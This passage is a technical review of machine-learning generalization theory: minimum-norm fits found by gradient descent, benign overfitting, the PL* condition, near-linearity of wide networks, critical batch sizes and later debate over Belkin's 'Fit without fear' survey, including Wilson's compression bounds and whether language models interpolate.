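The error is infinite at $p = n$, then falls steadily as $p$ grows. When $n = 0.6D$ and there is no noise, fitting all $D$ coefficients gives an error of 0.4. The best model with $p < n$ has an error of 0.98, barely below the error of 1 from setting every coefficient to zero. With the same $n$ and $\sigma^2 = 1.5$, the largest model has an error of 1.3, which is worse than setting every coefficient to zero. By the formulas, these two options are equally good at $\sigma^2 = 1$, where the noise is as strong as the signal. The comparison puts small models at a disadvantage because they get a random selection of equally important coefficients. If some coefficients mattered more than others, a statistician who knew which ones could do much better with a small model.

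### Which exact fit gradient descent finds

In the Fourier experiment, Belkin and colleagues chose the minimum-norm solution deliberately. In linear models, gradient descent finds it without being told to. Take half the squared error as the loss in the small example:

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \nabla \mathcal{L}(w) = (w_1 + w_2 - 1)\,(1, 1).$$

Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts the gradient times a step size from the weights. Starting at $(0, 0)$ with a step size of 0.25, the weights go to $(0.25, 0.25)$, then $(0.375, 0.375)$, then $(0.4375, 0.4375)$. The predictions are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the error halves at each step. The weights stay equal and approach $(1/2, 1/2)$.

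The general argument has the same structure. The gradient of the squared loss is always a weighted sum of the training inputs, so a search that starts at zero never leaves the space that those inputs span. Any two exact fits differ by a vector perpendicular to that space. The space therefore contains only one exact fit, and by the Pythagorean theorem every other exact fit is longer. Belkin notes that the result also holds for stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time, and for kernel machines.

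The loss function does not favor shorter weight vectors, so the result depends on the starting point as well as the algorithm. From $(1/2, -1/2)$, the same procedure ends at $(1, 0)$, because no step changes the difference between the two weights.

### When fitting the noise is harmless

So far the example has had a correct label. Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when the minimum-norm fit to noisy labels predicts almost as well as the best linear rule. The answer depends on how much the inputs vary in different directions. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ be the variances along the principal directions of the data. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the top $k$:

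$$r_k = \frac{\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots}{\lambda_{k+1}}, \qquad R_k = \frac{(\lambda_{k+1} + \lambda_{k+2} + \cdots)^2}{\lambda_{k+1}^2 + \lambda_{k+2}^2 + \cdots}.$$

Both equal the number of remaining directions if those all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a constant times $n$. This separates a few strong directions, in which the model learns the signal, from a long tail of weak ones. If the largest variance is 1, the fit is benign when three ratios go to zero as the data grow:

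$$\frac{r_0}{n}, \qquad \frac{k^*}{n}, \qquad \frac{n}{R_{k^*}}.$$

The ratio $r_0/n$ controls the distortion of the signal. The other two ratios control the error from label noise, which is $\sigma^2(k^*/n + n/R_{k^*})$ up to constant factors, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of that noise.

Suppose there are 1,000 examples, ten directions with variance 1 and 100,000 directions with variance 0.0001. The strong and weak directions each have a total variance of 10, so $r_0 = 20$ and the first ratio is 0.02. Here $k^* = 10$ and $R_{k^*} = 100{,}000$, so the other two ratios are both 0.01. The fit can absorb each label's noise by spreading it across many weak directions, whose contributions mostly cancel on a new input. With only 2,000 weak directions, the noise would be spread across too few of them and would substantially increase the prediction error. The extra parameters therefore help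 in this setting by absorbing noise, which requires the directions that hardly matter for prediction to greatly outnumber the examples.

The conditions for a benign fit are strict when the data have infinitely many dimensions and a fixed distribution. Among variances that fall off like $k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, only $\alpha = 1$ with $\beta > 1$ gives a benign fit. A faster power law gives the tempered fits that Mallinar and colleagues described. Benign fits are much easier to get when the dimension is finite but grows faster than the sample size, for example if every input coordinate has a little independent noise. Bartlett and colleagues warn that their theorem does not directly cover neural networks, even very wide ones, because it assumes inputs built from independent components.

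The choice of norm matters here too. Optimizers such as Adam, a standard method for training networks, can favor fits whose largest absolute weight is as small as possible. Barzilai and Shamir (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that overfitting can be benign for this norm and a family of others, again if there are many weak directions to absorb the noise. Benign overfitting can fail for the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute weights. If the inputs are random signs with suitable scaling, the excess error of the minimum-$\ell_1$ fit can grow like $\sigma^2 \log n$. Earlier positive results for this norm relied on Gaussian inputs. In the small example, the $\ell_1$ norm doesn't distinguish the two fits, since the weights of both add up to 1.

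### Why a downhill search reaches an exact fit

Training a neural network means minimizing a loss that is not convex. A convex function is bowl-shaped, meaning the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Gradient descent on such a function cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Classical analyses of non-convex problems assume that the loss is convex near each minimum. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) argue in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* that over-parameterized models generally lack even this local convexity.

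We can see why by keeping the example's data point but letting the model square its weights, so that it predicts $w_1^2 x_1 + w_2^2 x_2$. The exact fits are now the solutions of $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1$, which form a circle. The midpoint between any two points on the circle lies inside it, where the loss is positive. A convex function that is zero at two points cannot be positive between them. Since the two exact fits can be arbitrarily close together, the loss is not convex around any of its minima. In general, $n$ equations in $M$ unknowns leave a solution set with $M - n$ dimensions, and for a nonlinear model there is no reason for that set to be flat.

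The replacement for convexity is the PL* condition, which adapts an inequality that Boris Polyak proposed in 1963 and Stanisław Łojasiewicz studied independently. A loss satisfies it with constant $\mu > 0$ in a region if, everywhere in that region,

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla \mathcal{L}(w)\|^2 \;\ge\; \mu\, \mathcal{L}(w).$$

The slope can then be small only where the loss is small, so a search cannot get stuck at a flat point where the loss is above zero. If the condition holds in a large enough ball around the starting point, the ball contains an exact fit, and gradient descent with a suitable step size converges to one exponentially fast. The minima may form any curved shape.

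The constant comes from the tangent kernel. Let $F(w)$ be the list of the model's predictions on the $n$ examples and $J$ the table of their derivatives with respect to the $M$ parameters. The tangent kernel is the $n \times n$ matrix $K = JJ^\top$, whose entries are inner products between the gradients of two predictions. For $\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\|F(w) - y\|^2$, the gradient is $J^\top(F(w) - y)$, and therefore

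$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla \mathcal{L}\|^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(F - y)^\top K\,(F - y) \;\ge\; \lambda_{\min}(K)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\|F - y\|^2 = \lambda_{\min}(K)\,\mathcal{L}.$$

So $\mu$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ over the region. In the linear example $J = (1, 1)$, and $K$ is the single number $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$, so $\mu = 2$. With a small enough step size $\eta$, the condition guarantees that each step multiplies the loss by at most $1 - \eta\mu$. With $\eta = 0.25$, this bound is one half. The loss falls further, to a quarter of its previous value, because each step halves the error and the loss is proportional to the error squared.

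With squared weights, $K = 4(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, which equals 4 at every exact fit but 0 at the origin. The loss at the origin is $1/2$, but the gradient is zero, so gradient descent that starts there never moves. Belkin argues by counting dimensions that such points should be rare, forming a set with $M - n + 1$ fewer dimensions than the parameter space. Here the parameter space is a plane and the difference is two, so the set is a single point. Each extra parameter increases the difference by one. With fewer parameters than examples, $K$ always has a zero eigenvalue, so the PL* condition never holds.

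### Why wide networks are nearly linear

Counting dimensions makes the PL* condition plausible, but a proof has to keep the smallest eigenvalue away from zero along the whole path of training. For wide networks this is possible because they behave almost like linear models. Belkin illustrates the point with a network that has one input, $m$ hidden units and fixed output signs $v_i = \pm 1$:

$$f(w, x) = \frac{v_1\,\alpha(w_1 x) + \cdots + v_m\,\alpha(w_m x)}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

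Here $\alpha$ is a smooth nonlinear function. Each weight affects only its own unit, so the matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) is diagonal, with entries $\pm x^2 \alpha''(w_i x)/\sqrt{m}$. The Hessian's norm is the largest absolute value among these entries, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$. The gradient does not shrink, because its squared length adds contributions from all $m$ units.

If the weights move a total distance of at most $R$, the output differs from its linear approximation by at most $R^2/2$ times the largest Hessian norm along the way. With 10,000 units, $x = 1$, $R = 1$ and $|\alpha''| \le 1$, the difference is at most 0.005. The output can still change by an amount of order 1, because the effects of many tiny weight changes add up. The network becomes nearly linear in its weights but stays nonlinear in its input $x$. Similar bounds hold for deep networks with random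 starting weights if every hidden layer is wide and the output layer is linear.

A function that is linear in its weights has a constant gradient, and so a constant tangent kernel $K$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler discovered that a neural network's tangent kernel also becomes constant as its width $m$ goes to infinity. Training such a network amounts to training a kernel machine, though whether real networks behave this way is disputed. The smallest eigenvalue of $K$ at the random start is essentially independent of the width, and within a fixed distance of that start it changes by at most order $1/\sqrt{m}$. A wide enough network therefore satisfies the PL* condition throughout the ball that gradient descent needs to converge.

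Width alone does not guarantee near-linearity. If a nonlinear function $\phi$ acts on the output, the Hessian of $\phi(f)$ is

$$\phi'(f)\,H + \phi''(f)\,\nabla f\, \nabla f^\top,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of $f$. The term with $H$ still shrinks, but the other one is as large as the squared gradient, whatever the width. A single narrow layer in the middle of a network can have the same effect. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, causes a different problem. It reaches zero only for infinitely large outputs, so training eventually leaves every ball in which the approximation holds.

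Near-linearity is a convenient way to satisfy the PL* condition, but it isn't the only way, and gradient descent can succeed without it. If a system satisfies the PL* condition, applying a well-behaved transformation to its outputs preserves a condition of the same kind. This result yields convergence proofs for wide networks with a nonlinear output layer.

### Why small batches are enough

In practice, hardly anyone computes the gradient over the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent estimates it at each step from a small random batch of examples. In classical problems, this randomness keeps the predictions from settling unless the step size shrinks. Suppose the training set contains the example with features $(1, 1)$ and label 1, and a copy with label 0. The best prediction is 0.5, but with a step size of 0.25, each step moves the prediction halfway to the label drawn, so from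 0.5 it jumps to 0.75 or 0.25.

If an exact fit exists, this noise disappears near the solution. Every example's loss goes to zero there, so its gradient does too, and the choice of batch no longer matters. Stochastic gradient descent with a fixed step size then converges exponentially fast on convex losses. The idea goes back to a method for solving linear equations that Stefan Kaczmarz published in 1937. Two researchers who later joined the collaboration helped develop it. Vershynin analyzed a randomized version with Thomas Strohmer in 2009, and Srebro improved the rates for general convex losses with Deanna Needell and Rachel Ward in 2014.

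In 2018 Siyuan Ma, Raef Bassily and Belkin calculated how large a batch is worth using. Up to a critical size $m^*$, one step with a batch of $m$ examples achieves about as much as $m$ steps with one example each. Beyond $m^*$, a larger batch adds almost nothing, and one step is about as good as a step with the full gradient. For squared loss and a linear model,

$$m^* = \frac{\max_i \|x_i\|^2}{\lambda_{\max}(H)},$$

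where $\lambda_{\max}(H)$ is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian. In the small example both numbers are 2, so $m^* = 1$. If inputs of squared length 10 vary equally in ten directions, with variance 1 in each, $m^*$ is 10.

The critical size hardly depends on the number of examples, so the reduction in computation grows in proportion to the training set. With $n = 10^6$ examples and $m^* = 10$, a step on ten examples makes about as much progress as a step on a million, with $1/10^5$ of the computation. For kernel methods, Belkin reports critical sizes below 100 in practice. The analysis applies only to convex losses, and neural network losses are not convex. Under the PL* condition, the known bounds do not show a clear advantage for small batches over full gradient descent, although Belkin considers there to be good experimental evidence of a similar reduction in neural networks.

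## How was the argument received, and what did later work change?

Later researchers accepted most of Belkin's examples but disputed how surprising they are and how much of deep learning they describe. Andrew Gordon Wilson of New York University argued in 2025 that decades-old theory already explains them. His argument works fairly well for correctly labeled data, but not for the exact fits to noisy labels on which Belkin's case rests. Other theorists found tasks on which wide networks do badly if they behave like kernel machines. Large language models, which are often trained on each piece of text about once, may never fit their training data exactly.

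Most of these responses address the research papers behind the survey, not the survey itself. Wilson, for example, cites Belkin's 2018 and 2019 papers and thanks him for discussions, but does not cite "Fit without fear".

An exception is *Double Descent* (Trefethen, 2026), a one-page column for mathematicians that recommends the survey and closes by quoting its title. Nick Trefethen, a numerical analyst at Harvard, takes 51 evenly spaced samples of $\tanh(10x)$, a smooth step, and fits them with polynomials of degree 0 to 100. The largest error falls at first, then climbs above ten million at degree 50, where the polynomial first passes through every point. It then falls again until about degree 58. The samples contain no noise, so the peak does not require label noise.

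Trefethen asks whether anyone had put the two halves of this curve together before 2019. Vallet and co-authors had done so in 1989 for minimum-norm linear regression. Trefethen also points out that the error does not go to zero as the degree grows, and that more targeted methods do better on such a simple problem. Penalizing the higher degrees improves the fit, and Wilson bases his argument on a penalty of that kind.

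### Wilson's case that the phenomena are old

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent, benign overfitting and the success of over-parameterized models are not unique to neural networks and are not a reason to rethink the theory of generalization. He unifies them through the idea of a soft inductive bias, in which a method allows complicated functions but prefers simple ones among those that fit the data.

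Wilson's running example is a polynomial $\sum_j w_j x^j$ of very high degree, trained to fit the data under the penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma > 1$. If $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty on $x$ and 1,024 on $x^{10}$. The model learns a straight line when the data lie on one, but uses the higher powers to fit pure noise. Wilson shows a polynomial of degree 150 doing both. He also repeats the randomized-label experiment of Zhang and co-authors with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic relative of the kernel machine. It fits every label in CIFAR-10, including the altered ones, and its predictions get steadily worse as the share of altered labels rises but remain reasonable.

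Oneto, Ridella and Anguita had already argued in *Do we really need a new theory to understand over-parameterization?* (2023) that existing theories explain much of why larger models predict better.

Belkin and Wilson agree on much of this. Belkin builds the survey on linear regression and kernel machines because he thinks the puzzles of deep learning are easier to study there. Wilson acknowledges that the 2019 double descent paper also covered models other than neural networks. Both quote the same textbook warning against zero training error. They disagree about whether a bound that adds a complexity term to the training error can explain why the warning fails.

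Wilson's main candidate is the countable-hypothesis bound. Before seeing the data, one gives every candidate predictor $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. For error rates, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate then satisfies

$$R(h) \;\le\; R_{\text{emp}}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The proof allows each candidate a failure probability of $\delta P(h)$ and adds these up, so the bound depends on the weight $P(h)$ of the candidate that training selects and not on the number of candidates. A natural choice is to give a weight of about $2^{-C}$ to a predictor that fits in a file of $C$ bits, which makes $\ln(1/P(h))$ about $C \ln 2$. A network with millions of parameters can then get a good guarantee if its trained parameters compress well.

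Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and co-authors proved, with 95% confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. In the formula above, with 50,000 training images and no training error, this guarantee would require compressing the network to a file of about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes. That figure only indicates the scale, because Lotfi and co-authors may have used a different version of the bound. Recent bounds of this type get tighter as networks grow, because larger networks compress better after training.

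Belkin's survey hardly engages with this line of work. Its bibliography includes the 1987 paper *Occam's razor* by Anselm Blumer and co-authors, which contains an early theorem connecting short descriptions with good prediction. It omits the main papers on PAC-Bayes bounds, which extend the idea from a single predictor to a distribution over predictors. Wilson also relies on these bounds.

### The compression bound on noisy labels

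Belkin's hard case was a two-class problem with 40% of the labels wrong, where a useful error bound has to fall between 0.4 and 0.5. Wilson's bound cannot fall in that range, because memorizing random errors takes too many bits.

To see why, fix the training inputs. Every exact fit determines the whole list of $n$ labels, so its weight $P(h)$ can be no larger than the total weight on predictors that produce that list. The weights therefore amount to a code for lists of labels, and no code can describe random errors in fewer bits, on average, than their entropy. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the entropy per label is

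$$b = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.4$ this is 0.97 bits. With zero training error and large $n$, the bound is at least $\sqrt{0.97 \ln 2 / 2} \approx 0.58$, which is worse than guessing. PAC-Bayes bounds of the same square-root form have the same lower limit if every predictor in the distribution fits the data exactly.

*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* confirms the count of bits with a theorem that every exact fit stores exactly $n$ times the entropy of the label given the input. Anyone with the trained model and the training inputs can read off all the labels, so the model contains all of their randomness.

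A predictor with expected error $R$ fits $n$ independent examples with probability $(1-R)^n$. For exact fits, using this probability instead of the general formula improves the bound slightly, but the bound is still at least $1 - 2^{-b}$ for large $n$. The table compares these minimum values with the Bayes risk and with the error of the one-nearest-neighbor rule, measured on equally noisy test labels.

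| Wrong labels | Bayes risk | Nearest neighbor | Floor of Wilson's bound | Floor of the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

The sharper compression bound could therefore beat guessing at 40% noise, reaching 0.49 instead of 0.5. But it gets back to 0.5 at one bit per example, which leaves 0.03 bits per example for everything the model has learned apart from the noise.

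The more serious problem is that the floors are the same for good and bad exact fits. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* compares a local majority vote with the nearest-neighbor rule in an example where the noise takes 0.595 bits per label, so the two floors are about 0.45 and 0.34 for both rules. Yet the majority vote has an error of 0.151 and the nearest-neighbor rule 0.275. The rules also differ in how much a prediction varies when one draws a new training set. The paper measures this variation as an entropy, which is 0.007 bits for the majority vote and 0.642 bits for the nearest-neighbor rule.

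Wilson's summary of the literature fits this calculation. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained informative PAC-Bayes bounds for networks trained on ordinary MNIST labels, but vacuous ones for noisy labels. Wilson counts this contrast as a success, because Zhang and co-authors had asked only that a measure of complexity distinguish natural labels from random ones. Belkin asked for more than that, a bound close to the Bayes risk at every noise level. Part of the dispute is also about the meaning of "benign overfitting". Wilson uses the term mainly for a model that can fit pure noise but predicts well when trained on structured data, which need not involve fitting noisy labels exactly.

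Wilson's critique therefore refutes the claim that classical theory has nothing to offer over-parameterized networks, but it does not answer Belkin's argument about noise. The bound that Koehler and colleagues proved for linear regression comes closer because it can reach the Bayes risk, but it assumes Gaussian inputs.

### What remains puzzling

Nathan Srebro, another of the collaboration's principal investigators, separates the two phenomena in a similar way. In the lecture notes *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023), he and his five co-authors estimate that "we probably understand about 95% of double descent", with the harmless fitting of noise as the remaining 5%.

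They explain the second descent by a change in what the horizontal axis measures at the interpolation threshold. Adding parameters makes the model more complex below the threshold, but above it the model's size only determines how well it approximates an infinitely large one. They illustrate this with the task of filling in a large matrix from some of its entries. They write the matrix as a product $UV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ have $d$ columns each. When $d$ is small, it limits the rank of the matrix and so controls complexity. When $d$ is large enough for an exact fit, the method picks the fit with the smallest nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values. Increasing $d$ further only brings the result closer to the smallest nuclear norm among all matrices that fit the known entries. If the nuclear norm is the right measure of simplicity for the task, the test error should keep falling.

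That account doesn't explain why the simplest exact fit should predict well when some of the labels are wrong. Gerbelot and colleagues consider the question settled for least squares, where the effective ranks of the data determine the answer, and call the general case a big challenge. They write that overfitting in practice often falls between benign and harmful, though much closer to benign. A small amount of regularization helps slightly, and its exact strength doesn't matter much.

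Researchers also disagree about where the preference for simple solutions comes from. The collaboration hypothesized that it comes from implicit regularization, and Gerbelot and colleagues note that different optimizers can reach the same training error but different test errors. Wilson replies that the optimizer's bias can help but isn't necessary. He cites an experiment by Ping-yeh Chiang and co-authors, who drew weights at random until they found a set with low training loss. These networks predicted about as well as trained ones. Wilson thinks this is because good solutions take up far more of the parameter space than bad ones. The positions are closer than they sound, since Gerbelot and colleagues also think the architecture matters most and choices such as batch size matter least.

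Experiments have not settled how real networks absorb noise. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026), in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, trained three fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 after changing 30% of the labels to wrong ones. The largest, with six hidden layers, learned the correctly labeled images in its first 100 passes through the data. It then began to fit the wrong labels, and its test loss rose. After about 7,000 passes the test loss started to fall again, even though the network now fitted nearly all the wrong labels.

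The two smaller networks fitted the noise just as closely, but their test loss did not recover. Kubo and colleagues looked inside the networks for the difference and found that, in the later layers, images with wrong labels came to produce activations unlike those of correctly labeled images of the same class. Test images that the network classified correctly produced activations similar to those of the correctly labeled group. This suggests how a network might keep memorized errors from affecting its other predictions. It can't be the whole explanation, because the middle-sized network separated the two groups about as well as the largest one and showed no second descent.

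Kubo and colleagues call the final state of the largest network benign overfitting, but they did not test whether its error approaches the Bayes risk as the amount of data grows. Their result is compatible with the tempered behavior that Mallinar and colleagues found. Kubo and colleagues see no consensus on the mechanism in deep networks.

### Are neural networks kernel machines?

Belkin left open whether the link between wide networks and kernel machines could explain how real networks perform. Later work found that the link explains some of their behavior but not an important part of it, how they learn features.

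The case for the link is strongest where Belkin most needed it. Montanari (2025), in the lecture slides *Overparametrized models*, considers a two-layer network with $N$ units and $d$ inputs in the regime where its tangent kernel stays fixed. With $n$ training examples, the network's expected error differs from that of the infinitely wide kernel machine by a term of order $\sqrt{n/(Nd)}$, up to logarithms. Since $Nd$ is the number of parameters, the error levels off once there are many more parameters than examples, and adding more does no harm. An exact fit to the training data is nearly optimal when the signal is strong compared with the noise.

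But the same kernel machines learn slowly. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $d$ dimensions, and the kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs. If the number of training examples $n$ lies well between $d^{\ell}$ and $d^{\ell+1}$, the machine learns the part of the target that a polynomial of degree $\ell$ can express and essentially nothing more, whichever kernel of this type it uses. In 100 dimensions, it needs on the order of 10,000 examples to learn quadratic patterns and a million to learn cubic ones.

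Montanari's slides show how this hurts prediction on a simple task. The labels come from a single artificial neuron, $y = \sigma(\langle w^*, x\rangle)$ plus noise, where $\sigma$ is a smooth increasing function. A network with one such neuron can find $w^*$ by gradient descent from only slightly more than $d$ examples, and its excess error then shrinks roughly like $d/n$. A very wide network in the tangent-kernel regime also reaches zero training error, but its expected error stays large because it misses the higher-degree part of $\sigma$. With 100 inputs and 5,000 examples, it learns little beyond a linear function. The extra parameters make prediction worse, even though both networks can represent the correct rule.

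The single neuron succeeds because it learns which direction in the input space matters, which Wilson describes as learning the kernel. A fixed kernel gives a set measure of similarity between inputs, whereas a network adjusts the measure to the task. Two photographs of different faces turned at the same angle may have very different pixels, but a network trained to predict the angle can come to treat them as similar. Wilson adds that kernel methods can learn their measure of similarity too.

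Belkin's later research pursues that possibility. ML Anthology's *Belkin, Mikhail*, a list of publications, includes a 2025 paper that he co-wrote on grokking in "non-neural models" and two from 2026 on feature learning. A central object in this work is the average gradient outer product of a predictor $f$,

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x_i)\, \nabla f(x_i)^\top,$$

where the gradients are with respect to the input. The matrix records the directions in which the predictions change most. If $f$ depends only on the first input coordinate, every entry of $M$ is zero except the top left one. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel machine, computes $M$, uses it to stretch the important directions and shrink the others, and then fits again. The kernel thus adapts to the data without a neural network. This keeps the survey's strategy of studying deep learning through kernels, but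 gives up the fixed kernel.

Feature learning and kernel behavior can also occur in the same training run. At the Simons Foundation's 2025 annual meeting, Rong Ge of Duke University presented an over-parameterized linear model whose target depends on only a few inputs. Training first finds the relevant inputs, then enters a tangent-kernel phase in which the model memorizes the noise. The resulting model fits the data exactly and needs close to the smallest possible number of examples.

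### Do language models interpolate?

The survey's examples are mostly classifiers trained with many passes over a fixed dataset. Developers often train large language models on each piece of text only about once, and Wilson remarks that these models are often not over-parameterized. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That is one parameter for every 20 tokens, far short of the one per example that an exact fit typically needs.

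Training in a single pass also removes much of the puzzle of how a model with zero training error can predict well, because the training error never reaches zero. Gerbelot and colleagues explain that each new example gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected risk, so stochastic gradient descent reduces the expected risk directly. The model's loss on a fresh batch, measured before it trains on that batch, is a kind of test loss.

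Compression bounds also have better prospects here. Stored at 16 bits per parameter, Chinchilla takes 0.8 bits per training token before any compression. The simple bound does not apply directly, because neighboring tokens are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. Wilson reports that Lotfi and co-authors adapted it and obtained informative guarantees for language models with billions of parameters.

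Interpolation may still be relevant to language models. When a developer fine-tunes a large model with several passes over a few thousand examples, the model has far more parameters than examples and can again fit them exactly.

### Stopping before the end

Belkin had conceded that people who train neural networks usually stop before the fit is exact. In a talk at the Simons Foundation's meeting in September 2025, Peter Bartlett gave theoretical reasons for stopping early. He considered deep networks trained with the logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy. An exact fit would need infinitely large outputs, so the weights keep growing and only their direction settles. For a broad family of networks, Bartlett and his co-workers proved that this direction approaches one that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, which would put the training examples as far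 as possible on the correct side of the boundary.

A large margin can help prediction, but training approaches it logarithmically slowly. If the remaining distance shrinks like $1/\ln t$ after $t$ steps, halving it means continuing to $t^2$ steps, for example from a thousand to a million. The solution at the end of infinite training may therefore be a poor description of the networks people actually use. Bartlett then described over-parameterized problems in which stopping early gives better predictions than the limiting solution.

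In a talk at the same meeting, Srebro described a case where an exact fit would be undesirable. A small "teacher" network with random features learns a task imperfectly, and a "student" with many more random features trains only on the teacher's answers. A student that matched those answers everywhere would copy the teacher's mistakes. Srebro and his co-authors proved that the student can do better than its teacher if its training stops early.
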